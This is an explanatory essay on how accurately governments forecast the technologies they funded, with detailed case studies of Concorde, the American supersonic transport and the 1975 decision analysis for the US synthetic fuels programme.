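# How Well Governments Have Forecast the Technologies They Bet On

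## What a public technology bet forecasts and how its failures are told apart

A public technology bet is a large commitment of public money to a named technology before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Examples include Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together; the American attempt, after the oil shocks of the 1970s, to make fuel from coal and shale; and US spending on COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. The usual economic case for such spending is that private firms cannot capture enough of the benefit to pay for the work themselves. *Government Support for Civilian Technology*, a 1992 report from the US National Academies, extended that case beyond basic research to the expensive stages between a laboratory result and a product. Its panel could point to successes such as computing, where government or military users supported every major American project between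 1945 and 1955, but it counted synthetic fuels as a failure. Failures that large become famous, which is one reason they are a poor sample of what usually happens.

Every bet rests on predictions. A bet may disappoint because those predictions were wrong, but also because the builders did the work badly or the government lost patience. These failures need different remedies. Better management, for example, cannot sell a product that nobody wants.

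### The forecasts inside a bet

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, which others can later compare with what did happen. Suppose a government commits £1 billion to developing a small hydrogen-powered airliner. The decision makes sense only if several forecasts hold:

- The aircraft will work, with the range, load and safety that the plan assumes.
- Development will cost about £1 billion, and the aircraft will be ready in about the year the plan gives.
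- Enough airlines will want it at the price they will have to pay.
- Rival products, such as ordinary jets burning cleaner fuel, will not undercut it.
- Ministers and their successors will go on paying until it is finished.

Engineers can test whether the aircraft will fly, but they can't test a forecast of what jet fuel will cost in fifteen years. Planners can easily fail to write down their forecasts about rivals and lasting support. A sponsor can be reasonably confident of each forecast and still be likely to lose the bet. If each of the five forecasts has an 80% chance of coming true, and they are independent, all five come true about one time in three. Real forecasts are linked, since a delay raises the cost, gives rivals time and makes ministers impatient. The chance that all five come true is therefore somewhat better than one in three, and failures tend to occur together.

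*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) covers 2,062 investment projects of eight types, in which planners generally underestimated costs and overestimated benefits. Under the *Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, officials must therefore raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefit. If a department has records of similar past proposals, their average error should guide the size of the adjustment.

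### Forecasts, targets and conditional forecasts

Forecasts, targets and conditional forecasts can sound alike. For the hydrogen airliner, "We expect the aircraft to enter service in 2040" is a forecast. "The aircraft will enter service by 2036" is a target, a date the government says it will meet, which may differ from the date it expects. "If Parliament votes £100 million a year for ten years, we expect the aircraft to enter service in 2040" is a conditional forecast, which applies only if the condition is met. If the aircraft enters service in 2040, the government will have missed its target by four years, but its forecast will have been correct.

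Textbooks make the same distinction. In OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a forecast is the most accurate prediction that the available information allows, and a goal is what someone would like to happen. Organisations too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. Some funders deliberately keep the two apart. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam, describes budgets that take several figures from one range of possible costs. Contractors work to a P30 figure, a target that estimators expect most of them to miss because the final cost has only a 30% chance of staying within it. The project manager holds money up to P50, and the funder keeps a reserve up to P80.

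Governments seldom separate targets clearly from forecasts, so a bet should be judged by the figure on which the decision rested. If officials argued for funding an airliner by counting its benefits from a target date of 2036, they used that target as a forecast, and it is fair to judge it as one.

If a forecast for 2040 is conditional on continued funding and Parliament cuts the money after three years, the cut doesn't show that the forecast was false. But a government that started the project because of that forecast was also predicting that Parliament would keep funding it, and that prediction failed.

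### Telling the failures apart

A failed bet is a forecasting failure if the project would have missed its purpose even if delivered as planned, as when an airliner arrives on time and to specification but airlines do not buy it. It is an execution failure if the project would have met its purpose if delivered as planned, but people designed, managed or built it badly. If the funder cut, changed or ended the programme before anyone could test the forecast, the bet ended through withdrawal of support. The purpose has to be the one the government gave when it committed the money, because struggling projects tend to acquire new purposes, such as jobs or national prestige, that are easier to meet.

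The test comes from the evaluation of social programmes, where *Essence of program theory* separates implementation failure ("not done right") from theory failure ("done right but still did not work"). Collins, in *Program theory*, uses the example of a scheme that gives people apples to improve their health. If nobody delivered the apples, the implementation failed. If the apples arrived but people didn't eat them, the scheme broke down at the next step. If people ate them and their vitamin C levels did not rise, the theory was wrong. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by measuring intermediate results such as vitamin C levels. Similarly, without a record of technical milestones, unit costs and orders, an evaluator can't tell why an airliner failed. The UK government's *Magenta Book*, which gives guidance to officials, similarly separates the questions of whether staff are delivering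 a project as intended, whether it is working as intended, and how its results compare with the original appraisal's predictions.

A third verdict, withdrawal of support, is needed because a technology programme that runs for ten or fifteen years has to survive several elections. It is also the easiest verdict to abuse. Sponsors of a cancelled project can always claim that it would have succeeded with a little more time, and funders often cancel because the forecasts have begun to look wrong. So it is better to ask whether the project would have met its purpose if finished. The American synthetic fuels programme ended in 1986 amid collapsing energy prices, a hostile administration and administrative trouble, yet the National Academies panel concluded that engineers could build and run such plants to specification. On that evidence, the programme ended before its plan was complete, but a price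 forecast had already failed, and more years of funding would not have corrected it.

### Dividing a cost overrun

The test works least well on cost. When a project costs far more than estimated, the estimate was wrong, but the team may also have wasted money. In 2004 Ontario Power Generation, a public utility, approved a 10.2-kilometre water tunnel at Niagara for CAD 985 million. It finished the tunnel in 2013, 42 months late, for about CAD 1.5 billion. The boring machine had advanced 6.06 metres a day instead of the planned 14.55. The company blamed the rock, but one could equally blame the planners for assuming good rock.

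Flyvbjerg and Budzier blame cost overruns in general on the planners. If overruns were bad luck, they argue, errors would scatter evenly around zero and shrink as estimators learned. In their sample of hydroelectric dams, 77% went over budget, and the average overrun has not fallen in sixty years. The argument against bad luck is strong, but taken strictly it leaves no room for execution failure, because it treats any mismanagement as something the estimator should have foreseen.

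A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among similar past projects, or how large it typically was. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the final cost of 11,011 projects of 23 types with the cost estimated at the final decision to invest, in constant prices. The average overrun was 15% for roads, 60% for aerospace, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power.

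Suppose the hydrogen airliner, estimated at £1 billion, ends up costing £2.4 billion. An official who had looked up the aerospace record would have expected something like £1.6 billion, so £0.6 billion of the £1.4 billion overrun was foreseeable on the day of the decision and counts as forecasting error. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* reports that a fixed contingency is often 10%, which would have covered £0.1 billion. The other £0.8 billion is more than aerospace projects usually overrun, so it makes sense to look for bad work there, though the aircraft may have been harder to build than most. The £0.6 billion also includes some bad work, because the past projects in the record had bad managers too, but the funder could have allowed for the usual amount of mismanagement and did not.

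An average overrun is a crude guide because a few disasters can dominate it. Among the dams in the Muskrat Falls report, the average overrun was 96% and the median 32%. One dam at Višegrad overran by 5,142%, which accounts for 19 of the 96 percentage points even though 269 dams had cost data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues find that, outside solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines, extreme overruns are so common that the average on their fitted curve never stabilizes, however many projects are added. The share of similar projects that did as badly is a safer measure. In aerospace, 42% of projects overran by more than half, so an airliner that cost £1.6 billion would be unremarkable.

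The timing of an overrun is further evidence of its cause. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5%, most of which arose between the formal decision to build and the start of construction. During construction, most projects came in under their estimates. Cost growth before construction can hardly be the builders' fault, but it may come from politicians adding to the project as well as from a low first estimate.

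Forecasting from past projects raises two doubts. The first is that a new technology has no close precedents, so someone has to choose which old projects resemble it. Cost estimators for fusion power plants now borrow overrun figures from other very large projects. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) concedes that these figures may not transfer, but calls the practice the only pragmatic route to an empirical correction. The second doubt concerns the causes of overruns. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles on the method, describes critics who attribute overruns more to complexity and honest error than to bias, and who object that the figures record effects but not causes. The review calls the science "far from settled". The dispute matters less for sorting failures, because a base rate shows that an estimate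 was too low for its kind of project, whatever the estimator's reasons for choosing it.

### Good decisions, bad outcomes and stated probabilities

A forecasting failure need not mean a bad decision. Suppose the hydrogen airliner costs £1 billion and has a 30% chance of bringing benefits worth £5 billion, but otherwise brings nothing. Its expected value, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability, is £1.5 billion. A government that cares about the average result should accept, even though it has a 70% chance of losing the whole £1 billion. A government that accepts a 5% chance of the same benefits at the same cost has decided badly even if the project succeeds. Decisions should be judged by whether the probabilities behind them were reasonable given what officials knew, or could have found out, at the time.

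A single result is weak evidence of whether a forecast's probability was right. If a forecaster gave the airliner a 60% chance and a sceptic gave it 40%, its failure shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.5 in the sceptic's favour. A failure is stronger evidence against a more confident forecast. The planners of the Niagara tunnelling contract set aside CAD 96 million and 36 weeks to be 90% certain of meeting their targets. Well-calibrated 90% forecasts fail one time in ten, so the overrun alone does not refute theirs. But the project finished 42 months late, which suggests that their whole range of outcomes was too narrow.

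A run of forecasts would settle the matter, because it can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the projects given a 90% chance should succeed. The chance that seven or more out of ten such projects would fail is about one in 100,000, if the projects are independent. Few governments make enough large bets to build such a record quickly, and they can't build one at all if their forecasts don't include probabilities.

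A government can instead rely less on any single forecast by funding a portfolio of competing technologies at once, so that not all need to succeed. If five independent projects each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But independence is hard to achieve: five ways of making synthetic fuel all depend on high oil prices, so a fall in the price would make them all fail.

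A stage gate is a set point at which a project must meet a test to receive more money. Suppose a £100 million demonstration engine would reliably show whether the airliner belongs to the 30% that succeed. The government then spends the remaining £900 million only if the engine passes, and its expected cost falls from £1 billion to £370 million. Such a gate can test whether an engine works, and perhaps what it costs to make, but it provides little evidence of what airlines will want in 2045. The gate also affects how to classify a cancelled project. If the engine fails and the money stops, the project counts as a wrong forecast, which cost £100 million instead of £1 billion. If the engine passes and a new finance minister cancels the airliner anyway, the project counts as a withdrawal of support in the sense used here.

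## Concorde and the American supersonic transport

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to develop Concorde, which was to carry about 100 passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. The United States began a rival programme in 1963, for an aircraft that would be larger and faster. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but no airline outside Britain and France bought one. The American aircraft never flew, because Congress stopped paying for it in 1971.

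Supersonic travel looked like the obvious next step because jets had just replaced propeller aircraft on long routes, roughly doubling speeds, and military aircraft already flew faster than sound. The governments wrote down expected dates, costs and sales early on, so their forecasts are unusually easy to compare with what happened.

### The American forecasts

President Kennedy announced the American programme in June 1963, a day after news broke that Pan American Airways had taken options on Concorde. It was the first time the US government had directly supported developing a commercial aircraft (Bugos, *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, 1976). The government would pay 75% of the cost, up to $750 million, and the manufacturers would pay the rest.

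Powers and Power wrote *The Supersonic Transport* (1967) at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency in charge of the American project. The paper forecast that, if all went well, a prototype would fly by the end of 1970 and the airliner would enter service before the end of 1974. The government would invest about $1.2 billion, recover it after the 300th delivery and then collect royalties for 15 years. The paper put the potential market at up to 1,200 aircraft.

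*The Supersonic Transport* (Chatham and Huddle 1971), a study for Congress, gives lower forecasts of 500 sales by 1990 from the FAA, 515 from Boeing, which was to build the airframe, and 805 from the consultants Charles River Associates. Even 500 sales would have comfortably repaid the government. The near agreement between the FAA and Boeing is weak evidence for either forecast, because forecasters who share assumptions also make the same mistakes. Boeing's figure, for example, depended on air traffic growing sixfold between 1968 and 1990.

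The airlines' deposits were a better guide to demand. By June 1967, 26 airlines had reserved 112 places in the delivery queue, paying a deposit of $200,000 per place, refundable if the programme ended. The FAA and Boeing then raised the price of a place to $750,000 and made it non-refundable, and over the next four years airlines reserved only ten more. Most of the American airlines also agreed to risk $1 million for each place they already held, but by then that was less than 3% of the expected price of an aircraft.

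The estimated price had risen from $10–15 million in 1963 to $37 million by 1967. The government's share of the cost had risen to 90% because manufacturers found the original terms too risky. In October 1968 Boeing gave up the wing that had helped it win the contract, which swung forward for landing and back for cruising. The fixed wing that replaced it required faster landings and longer runways, and made the sonic boom about 40% stronger. Bugos thinks the change largely explains the growth in public opposition. Congress voted to end the programme in March 1971 and, after a brief reprieve, the Senate ended it on 19 May. The government had spent about $1 billion by then. Senators objected to the noise, the possible damage to the ozone layer and climate, the doubtful sales, and the use of public money for something that few people would use.

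### The British forecasts

A committee of British aircraft firms, airlines and government engineers recommended a supersonic airliner in 1959. Nick Gardner, who estimated Concorde's development costs for the government, recalled in *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) that the committee had expected development to cost £75–95 million and sales to reach 150 to 500 aircraft. He could not remember any economists on the committee.

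Officials were more careful by November 1962, when the Cabinet had to decide. They estimated that development would cost £150 million, split equally between Britain and France. The estimate could be wrong by at least £20 million either way, and they thought the cost was more likely to rise than fall. If supersonic aircraft took over every route longer than 1,000 miles outside Russia and China, they calculated, airlines would need somewhat more than 400 by 1975. Officials then excluded the American market, where airlines might wait for an American aircraft, and assumed that slower jets would keep 40% of the other routes. That left about 170. Because airlines elsewhere might also wait for a rival aircraft, and high running costs might deter buyers, they forecast sales of "substantially less than 170".

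British Treasury officials concluded in February 1962 that Concorde's costs were certain to escalate and that it could not compete profitably with subsonic jets, as Kelsey (2023) shows from government archives in *When Missions Fail*. Henry Brooke, the Treasury minister dealing with the project, worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state-owned airline that was supposed to fly the aircraft, would invest their own money. BOAC took part only because the government agreed to bear the airline's risk until test flights had shown whether the aircraft suited its needs.

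| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft, entry into service | Before the end of 1974 | Congress ended the programme in 1971 |
| American aircraft, price | $10–15 million (1963) | $37 million by 1967 |
| American aircraft, sales | 500 by 1990, with 300 needed to repay the government | None |
| Concorde, entry into service | Shortly after 1970 | January 1976 |
| Concorde, development cost | £150 million | £1,100 million |
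| Concorde, sales | Substantially fewer than 170 | 9 orders, all from the British and French national airlines |

The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, 16 of them production models and the rest prototypes or pre-production aircraft. Gardner put the development cost at £1,100 million, and another participant put the total cost to public funds at over £1,700 million. Some of the increase came from inflation and the devaluation of the pound, so the overrun was smaller in real terms, but it was still far above the 60% average that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in aerospace.

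Much of the rest came from weight. Concorde weighed about 400,000 pounds at take-off. Half of that was fuel and only 25,000 pounds was payload, so there was almost no weight to spare. Gardner described how a heavier aircraft needed larger wheels to protect the runway. These did not fit inside the wing, so the engineers gave the wing a bulge. The bulge added drag, which meant the aircraft needed more fuel, a heavier structure to carry it, and then larger wheels again. The engineers had to redesign the aircraft at least twice, and each aircraft cost about four times as much to make as they had expected.

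One forecast of Concorde's weight and schedule came close. In 1967 Peter Champion, who worked on the project at the British Aircraft Corporation, used the weight gained by earlier projects as, in effect, a base rate. He predicted that Concorde would weigh 400,000 pounds and win its safety certificate in 1974. By his account, it weighed 405,000 pounds and won the certificate in 1976. Colleagues at first called his paper "dangerous nonsense", and the managing director told him to tear it up but later changed his mind. Champion told this story himself three decades later. If it is accurate, the company could have foreseen much of the growth in weight and cost with methods it already had.

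### Why airlines did not want supersonic aircraft

An aircraft creates pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. When it flies slower than that, the waves spread out in all directions and fade. When it flies faster, it outruns them, and they pile up on a cone that trails behind it. By the time the cone reaches the ground, the separate shocks have usually merged into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people hear a double bang. The cone sweeps along the ground for as long as the aircraft stays supersonic, so everyone under the flight path and for miles on either side hears the boom. Many people wrongly believed that it happened only once, as the aircraft "broke the sound barrier".

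Powers and Power explain why designers could not easily get rid of the sonic boom. The boom weakens with roughly the three-quarter power of distance, so flying twice as high cuts the pressure by only about 40%. Flying more slowly barely helps if the aircraft is still well above the speed of sound. A lighter aircraft makes a weaker boom but carries fewer passengers, and the shapes with the weakest booms had too much drag to cruise efficiently.

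Engineers could show that sonic booms seldom broke anything. In New Mexico the US Air Force subjected buildings to 680 successive booms at a planned pressure of 5 pounds per square foot, more than twice what an airliner would produce, and found no damage to materials in good condition. But people disliked even booms too weak to crack plaster. Powers and Power had expected them to get used to the noise, as they had to backfiring cars. In 1962 British officials had hoped that booms would be tolerable if the aircraft stayed subsonic below 35,000 feet, though they wanted more research. In 1970 the FAA proposed to ban civil supersonic flight over the United States wherever the boom would reach the ground, and it adopted a ban in 1973. Other countries took the same view, so airliners could fly supersonically only over oceans and empty land.

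Supersonic aircraft also had to compete with a new subsonic jet, the Boeing 747. A faster aircraft was supposed to earn more by making more trips a day. Chatham and Huddle compare aircraft by seat-miles per hour, setting the older Boeing 707 at 1. The planned American supersonic aircraft scored 5.0. Concorde scored 1.6, less than the 747's 2.1, because the 747 carried nearly three times as many people at under half the speed. In 1970 the US Department of Transportation estimated that running costs on a 2,644-mile flight would be 2.33 cents per seat-mile for a 747, 2.42 cents for the American supersonic aircraft and 2.79 cents for Concorde.

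Fuel accounts for much of Concorde's disadvantage. It carried 200,000 pounds of fuel for 100 seats, or about 2,000 pounds per passenger. Chatham and Huddle's weights for a fully loaded 747 leave room for about 258,000 pounds of fuel for 384 passengers, or roughly 670 pounds each. Each 10-cent increase in the price of a gallon therefore added about $30 to the cost of a Concorde seat and $10 to the cost of a 747 seat. The price of crude oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

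Concorde was already a poor commercial product before the oil shock, and expensive fuel made it worse. Sixteen airlines had taken 74 options on the aircraft by 1967, but Sir George Edwards of the British Aircraft Corporation called these "phoney orders" because they only reserved places in the queue. Pan American and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, nine months before the oil price began to climb, and the rest of the foreign market then collapsed. No new supersonic airliners appeared when oil became cheap again in the 1980s.

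The British officials feared an American aircraft that would fly at three times the speed of sound, but the danger came from a slower one with more seats. In the Cabinet paper, R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, whose committee had studied the proposal, mentioned that airlines might compete for ordinary people who wanted fares they could comfortably afford, and that supersonic flight might remain an exception. His committee was nevertheless inclined to believe that supersonic passenger travel was "sure to come".

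### Henderson's estimate and the gas-cooled reactors

In 1977 the economist David Henderson tried to estimate what Concorde had cost Britain. He had seen some of the decisions from inside, as a Treasury adviser and then as chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s. He called Concorde and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British nuclear power station design, "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind".

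Henderson used cost-benefit analysis, which compares the value of everything a project consumes with the value of everything it produces, in the prices of a single year. In this analysis an engineer's time is a cost, because the engineer could have been making something else, whereas ministers tended to count the same job as a benefit. Kelsey reports that Henderson found a combined loss of £4.4 billion in 1975 prices (about £33 billion in 2023 prices), which was 12 to 13 times what all British universities then spent on research and development. The estimate must have rested partly on forecasts, since Concorde had been flying passengers for less than two years and at least one of the power stations was years from completion. But the loss was so large that moderate errors would not have turned it into a gain.

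The reactor went wrong in a different way. In 1965 the government chose it for a large new nuclear programme, after the Atomic Energy Authority, which had designed it, and the state electricity board compared bids for a station at Dungeness in Kent. They found it cheaper than an American design. Alec Cairncross, the government's chief economist, suspected that the comparison was biased. Treasury officials wondered how the British reactor had become competitive so quickly, but felt they lacked the expertise to object. Some officials at the Ministry of Power feared that the design of the pressure vessel was unfinished and that changes would be expensive, and the electricity board refused to give the ministry's scientists the data they needed to check that the reactor was cheaper. The Treasury learned of neither problem. James Callaghan, the Chancellor, overrode his own officials because he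 did not want to harm exports, but no foreign country ever bought one of the reactors.

Dungeness B should have opened in 1970 but was not finished until 1983, at more than twice its planned cost after inflation. Britain did want the electricity, so the station would have met its domestic purpose if it had opened on time and at the promised price. That makes it look like an execution failure, but nuclear projects overrun their budgets by 120% on average, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, so much of the extra cost was normal for a nuclear project. Officials in 1965 did not have that record, but they could have asked whether the design was complete. The hope of exports was clearly a forecasting failure.

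### Who knew what, and why Britain carried on

Henderson blamed government engineers, who he thought had a monopoly on advice to ministers. He also blamed the civil service's secrecy and politeness, which kept departments from sharing doubts and left nobody personally responsible for bad advice. He believed that officials had still learned nothing by the late 1970s.

Kelsey's archival research largely confirms the first part. Two aeronautical engineers from the state's own research establishment ran the Concorde division, and they went on supporting the project after other senior officials in their ministry wanted to cancel it. But they had no monopoly on advice, and ministers heard plenty of doubts. The clearest case is from 1970, soon after Edward Heath's Conservative government took office. Officials told Geoffrey Rippon, the Minister of Technology, that Concorde was "not an economic project"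 and that scrapping it would save about £150 million. Officials at the Board of Trade, which looked after the airlines, told their minister, Michael Noble, to argue for cancellation. Rippon then told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge, and Noble avoided the question. In Kelsey's account, ministers misled the Cabinet without having been misled by their officials.

The Anglo-French treaty made Concorde hard to cancel. The draft agreement of July 1962 had covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000, but the treaty signed on 29 November committed both governments to develop and produce an aircraft and had no withdrawal clause. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, said that one could not begin something so large with the French by assuming that one would stop. When Harold Wilson's Labour government tried to withdraw in October 1964, its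 lawyers advised that France could win damages of about £200 million in the international court. The government gave in three months later. Roy Jenkins, then aviation minister, later heard strong but unconfirmed hints that the French had been close to letting the project end.

The American programme ran in phases, with competing designs and funding that Congress had to keep approving. This structure did not improve the programme's forecasts, but it let Congress act on its doubts. In 1973 a British parliamentary committee criticised the decision to take Concorde to completion in a single stage, with no points at which the government could pull out.

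Kelsey disputes Henderson's claim that officials learned nothing. In 1971 Heath set up a small unit to advise the whole Cabinet, and its head, Lord Rothschild, opened his paper on Concorde by calling it "a commercial disaster" that should never have been started. In late 1973 the manufacturers asked for another £150 million to develop a better version and forecast sales of at least 130, but officials from five parts of government rejected the forecast. In 1974 Britain and France agreed to build only the 16 aircraft already under way. Planners in the mid-1960s had assumed 150. In 1977 the same unit recommended abandoning British reactor designs for American ones, though ministers built two more gas-cooled stations.

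The refusal to put more money into Concorde is weak evidence that governments had learned to forecast better. It took little foresight, because by late 1973 the foreign airlines had withdrawn and even the manufacturers expected to sell only about 40 of the existing model. The change in method is stronger evidence. M. J. Michell, a former official who contributed to Owen's collection, recalled that the British and French governments set up a joint group to study Concorde's sales prospects seriously only in 1969, seven years after the treaty. When Airbus, the European aircraft maker, wanted public money for new jets in the 1980s, governments paid for independent sales forecasts before they decided.

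### How far the failure was one of forecasting

Concorde flew as its engineers had intended. It met its noise target, which was to be as quiet as the jets in service when work began, but newer jets were much quieter by the time it was ready. Management was often poor. Joint committees ran the project, and its regular cost reviews recorded the spending without controlling it. But better management would hardly have sold more aircraft, because taxpayers paid for development and the overrun never appeared in the price. Gardner recalled that some airlines would not have taken a Concorde as a gift, so the main failure was in forecasting.

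The sales forecast was far too high, but it may not have been the forecast that mattered, because ministers had not believed that the aircraft would pay. Butler's committee told the Cabinet that the case could not rest on normal expectations of an economic return. According to a 1966 brief for the prime minister, Britain would recover at most about £35 million of a £250 million outlay even with 150 sales. Sir Peter Baldwin, who worked in the Cabinet's secretariat in 1962, remembered Butler telling his colleagues that he thought they would go ahead and would regret it. Harold Macmillan, then the prime minister, ended the argument by refusing to let President de Gaulle build the aircraft alone.

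British ministers believed that supersonic travel was coming, and that a country which stayed out might lose its place among the makers of large airliners. Both beliefs were wrong. France and Germany began the subsonic Airbus in the late 1960s, and it became the European success that Concorde was supposed to be. The British government left the Airbus project in 1969 and did not rejoin for ten years. In 1970 the Cabinet also cancelled a British wide-bodied jet, the BAC 3-11, partly because it could not afford both that and Concorde. Ministers had also hoped that Concorde would win French goodwill for Britain's application to join the European Economic Community, but de Gaulle vetoed the application in January 1963, less than two months after the Concorde treaty.

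The American programme is harder to classify, because Congress withdrew its support before anyone could test the aircraft. The aircraft might have done better than Concorde, since it would have had more than twice as many seats and its estimated cost per seat-mile was only 4% above that of the 747. But those estimates were made before the oil shock, for an unbuilt aircraft whose price had already at least doubled. When supporters tried to continue with private money in 1971, they could not interest enough airlines, manufacturers or banks. Even if Congress had kept paying, the programme would probably have fallen short of its forecasts.

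### Later forecasts and supersonic flight in 2026

Forecasts of new supersonic airliners continued after the American programme ended. In May 1976 the head of the FAA, John McLucas, expected an American one by 1990–1995, according to Bugos. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, published *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, which describes five possible futures. In four of them somebody builds a new supersonic airliner, and the agency's analysts estimated a world market of 300 to 500 aircraft by 2010, even if they could fly supersonically only over water. In the fifth nobody builds one, which is what happened. The market estimate was conditional on somebody building one, so it was not strictly wrong. But a reader in Congress would have wanted to know how likely that was, and the analysts did not give a probability.

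No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since British Airways retired its Concordes in October 2003. The most advanced attempt to change that is by a private American company, Boom Supersonic, which flew a small test aircraft past the speed of sound in January 2025 and reported that the boom did not reach the ground. At speeds just above that of sound, the warmer air at lower altitudes can bend the shock wave back upwards. In October 2025 NASA first flew the X-59, whose long, thin shape should keep the shocks from merging, so that people below hear a thump instead of a bang. President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to replace the ban on supersonic flight over land with noise limits.

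These developments concern the sonic boom, but a small supersonic aircraft would still burn far more fuel per seat than a large subsonic one. Boom Supersonic's planned airliner would carry 60 to 80 passengers, fewer than Concorde. The company counts about 130 orders and options from airlines, more than the 74 options Concorde had in 1967, none of which led to a sale outside Britain and France.

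## The American synthetic fuels programme

The oil shock that made Concorde more expensive to fly also persuaded American politicians to pay for a new source of fuel. Synthetic fuel is oil or gas made from something else, usually coal or oil shale. Coal heated with steam and oxygen turns into gas, which operators can burn or convert into liquid fuel. Oil shale is a rock containing solid organic matter, which releases oil when heated to several hundred degrees. (The "shale oil" that American companies pump today is ordinary crude released by fracturing rock underground.) The chemistry was old by the 1970s. Britain produced oil from shale in the 1850s, and Germany ran much of its war effort in the Second World War on liquid fuel from coal.

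Customers will not pay more for a barrel of synthetic fuel than for a barrel of oil, so the producer has to sell at the price of oil. Most of the cost is the plant, which the producer must pay for before selling anything and then keep profitable for about twenty years. A company that can make synthetic fuel for $17 a barrel earns $2 a barrel when oil sells for $19, and loses $9 when oil sells for $8. Anyone who builds such a plant is therefore betting on the price of oil. In the 1970s that price depended largely on the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a cartel of oil-producing states that tried to keep it high.

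In January 1975 President Gerald Ford called for American industry to start making synthetic fuel on a commercial scale. His goal was 1 million barrels a day by 1985, when the country was using about 17 million barrels of oil a day in 1975. In February his officials formed a task force of more than 50 federal employees and as many consultants to work out how to meet the goal. Its November report, *Recommendations for a Synthetic Fuels Commercialization Program* (1975), contains an unusually explicit forecast with probabilities.

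### The 1975 decision analysis

The analysts compared four choices. The government could run no programme beyond research, or it could pay industry to build plants producing about 350,000, 1 million or 1.7 million barrels a day by 1985. They called the smallest of the three the "information program", because its main product would be knowledge of what such plants cost. In *Analysis of Alternate Scenarios for Synthetic Fuels Commercialization*, a chapter of the report, they set the problem out as a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every choice and every uncertain event:

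1. In 1975 the government picks one of the four programmes.
2. By 1985 the first plants have taught industry something, and companies form a new forecast of what synthetic fuel will cost in 1995.
3. OPEC turns out to be strong or weak in 1985, and the oil price follows.
4. Companies decide how much more capacity to build for the 1990s, from nothing to 5 million barrels a day.
5. In 1995 everyone learns the actual cost of synthetic fuel, the strength of OPEC, the price of oil and how much the United States needs to import.

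The decision tree had several thousand paths. The analysts worked out the benefit to the country along each path and used the results to calculate the expected value of each programme.

The forecasters gave OPEC a 50% chance of being strong in 1985, and an 80% chance of being in the same state ten years later. If OPEC was strong, oil would cost $11, $15 or $19 a barrel, in 1975 dollars. If it was weak, oil would cost $6, $8 or $10. The middle price had a weight of 50% in each case, and the other two had 25% each. The expected price was therefore $15 with a strong cartel and $8 with a weak one. Since the two were equally likely, the expected price in 1985 was $11.50, less than the roughly $14 that American refiners were already paying for imported oil.

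An appendix, *Data and Model Used in the Decision Analysis*, puts the cost of fuel from the first plants at $13.14, $17.06 or $23.56 a barrel, again with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The expected cost was about $17.70, $6 more than the expected price of oil. Multiplying the branch probabilities gives the first plants only about a 16% chance of undercutting imported oil in 1985.

A programme could still pay for itself, because companies would learn from the first plants how to build cheaper ones. The middle estimate of the cost in 1995 was $16.25 without a programme, $14.77 with the smallest one, $12.66 with the medium one and $11.61 with the largest. Cheaper fuel would persuade companies to build more. With a strong cartel and middling costs, they would add 1 million barrels a day in the 1990s without a programme and 2 million after the smallest one. But the losses on the first plants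 would come in the 1980s and the savings a decade later, and the analysts discounted future benefits by 10% a year. At that rate, a dollar a year throughout the 1980s counted for $4.20 and a dollar a year throughout the 1990s for $1.62. The results barely changed when the analysts tried 6%.

The table gives the expected results compared with running no programme, in billions of 1975 dollars.

| | 350,000 barrels a day | 1 million | 1.7 million |
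|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to consumers from cheaper fuel | 1.07 | 3.29 | 4.55 |
| Loss on producing the fuel | −2.71 | −8.74 | −15.77 |
| Smaller losses in an oil embargo | 0.43 | 1.18 | 2.23 |
| Environmental and social costs | −0.44 | −1.14 | −1.99 |
| Total | −1.65 | −5.41 | −10.98 |
| Chance of a strong cartel in 1985 needed to break even | 76% | 80% | 89% |

Every programme lost money on average, and the bigger ones lost more. The smallest had a 30% chance of doing better than no programme. It had a 10% chance of gaining more than $6.65 billion and a 10% chance of losing more than $9.23 billion.

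The analysts presented the 50% chance of a strong cartel as a judgement by the task force and its consultants. In *Policy Decision Analysis*, the chapter on method, they wrote that a major purpose of the work was to let people with different opinions compare them. The break-even figures are the most useful numbers in the report because they make this possible. A reader who distrusted the 50% could ask whether the chance was higher than the break-even figure of 76%, which is a much easier question than whether the country needed synthetic fuel. The analysts also tested other assumptions, and still found a loss when they cut the cost of synthetic fuel by $1 a barrel or ignored the environmental costs altogether.

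### Synthetic fuel as insurance

Supporters could accept all these figures and still favour the programme as insurance. People insure their houses even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they will claim. The programme would do best when OPEC was strong and oil was expensive, which was when the country would most need help. In *Cost and Benefits of Alternative Programs*, the task force suggested that the United States might accept an expected loss of $1.6 billion for this reason.

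By the task force's own estimates, the programme was poor insurance. If OPEC were certain to stay strong until the end of the century, the country would be $68.5 billion worse off than in the base case, and the smallest programme would gain $2.7 billion, about 4% of that loss. If OPEC were certain to stay weak, the same programme would lose $5.7 billion, more than twice what it would gain under a strong OPEC.

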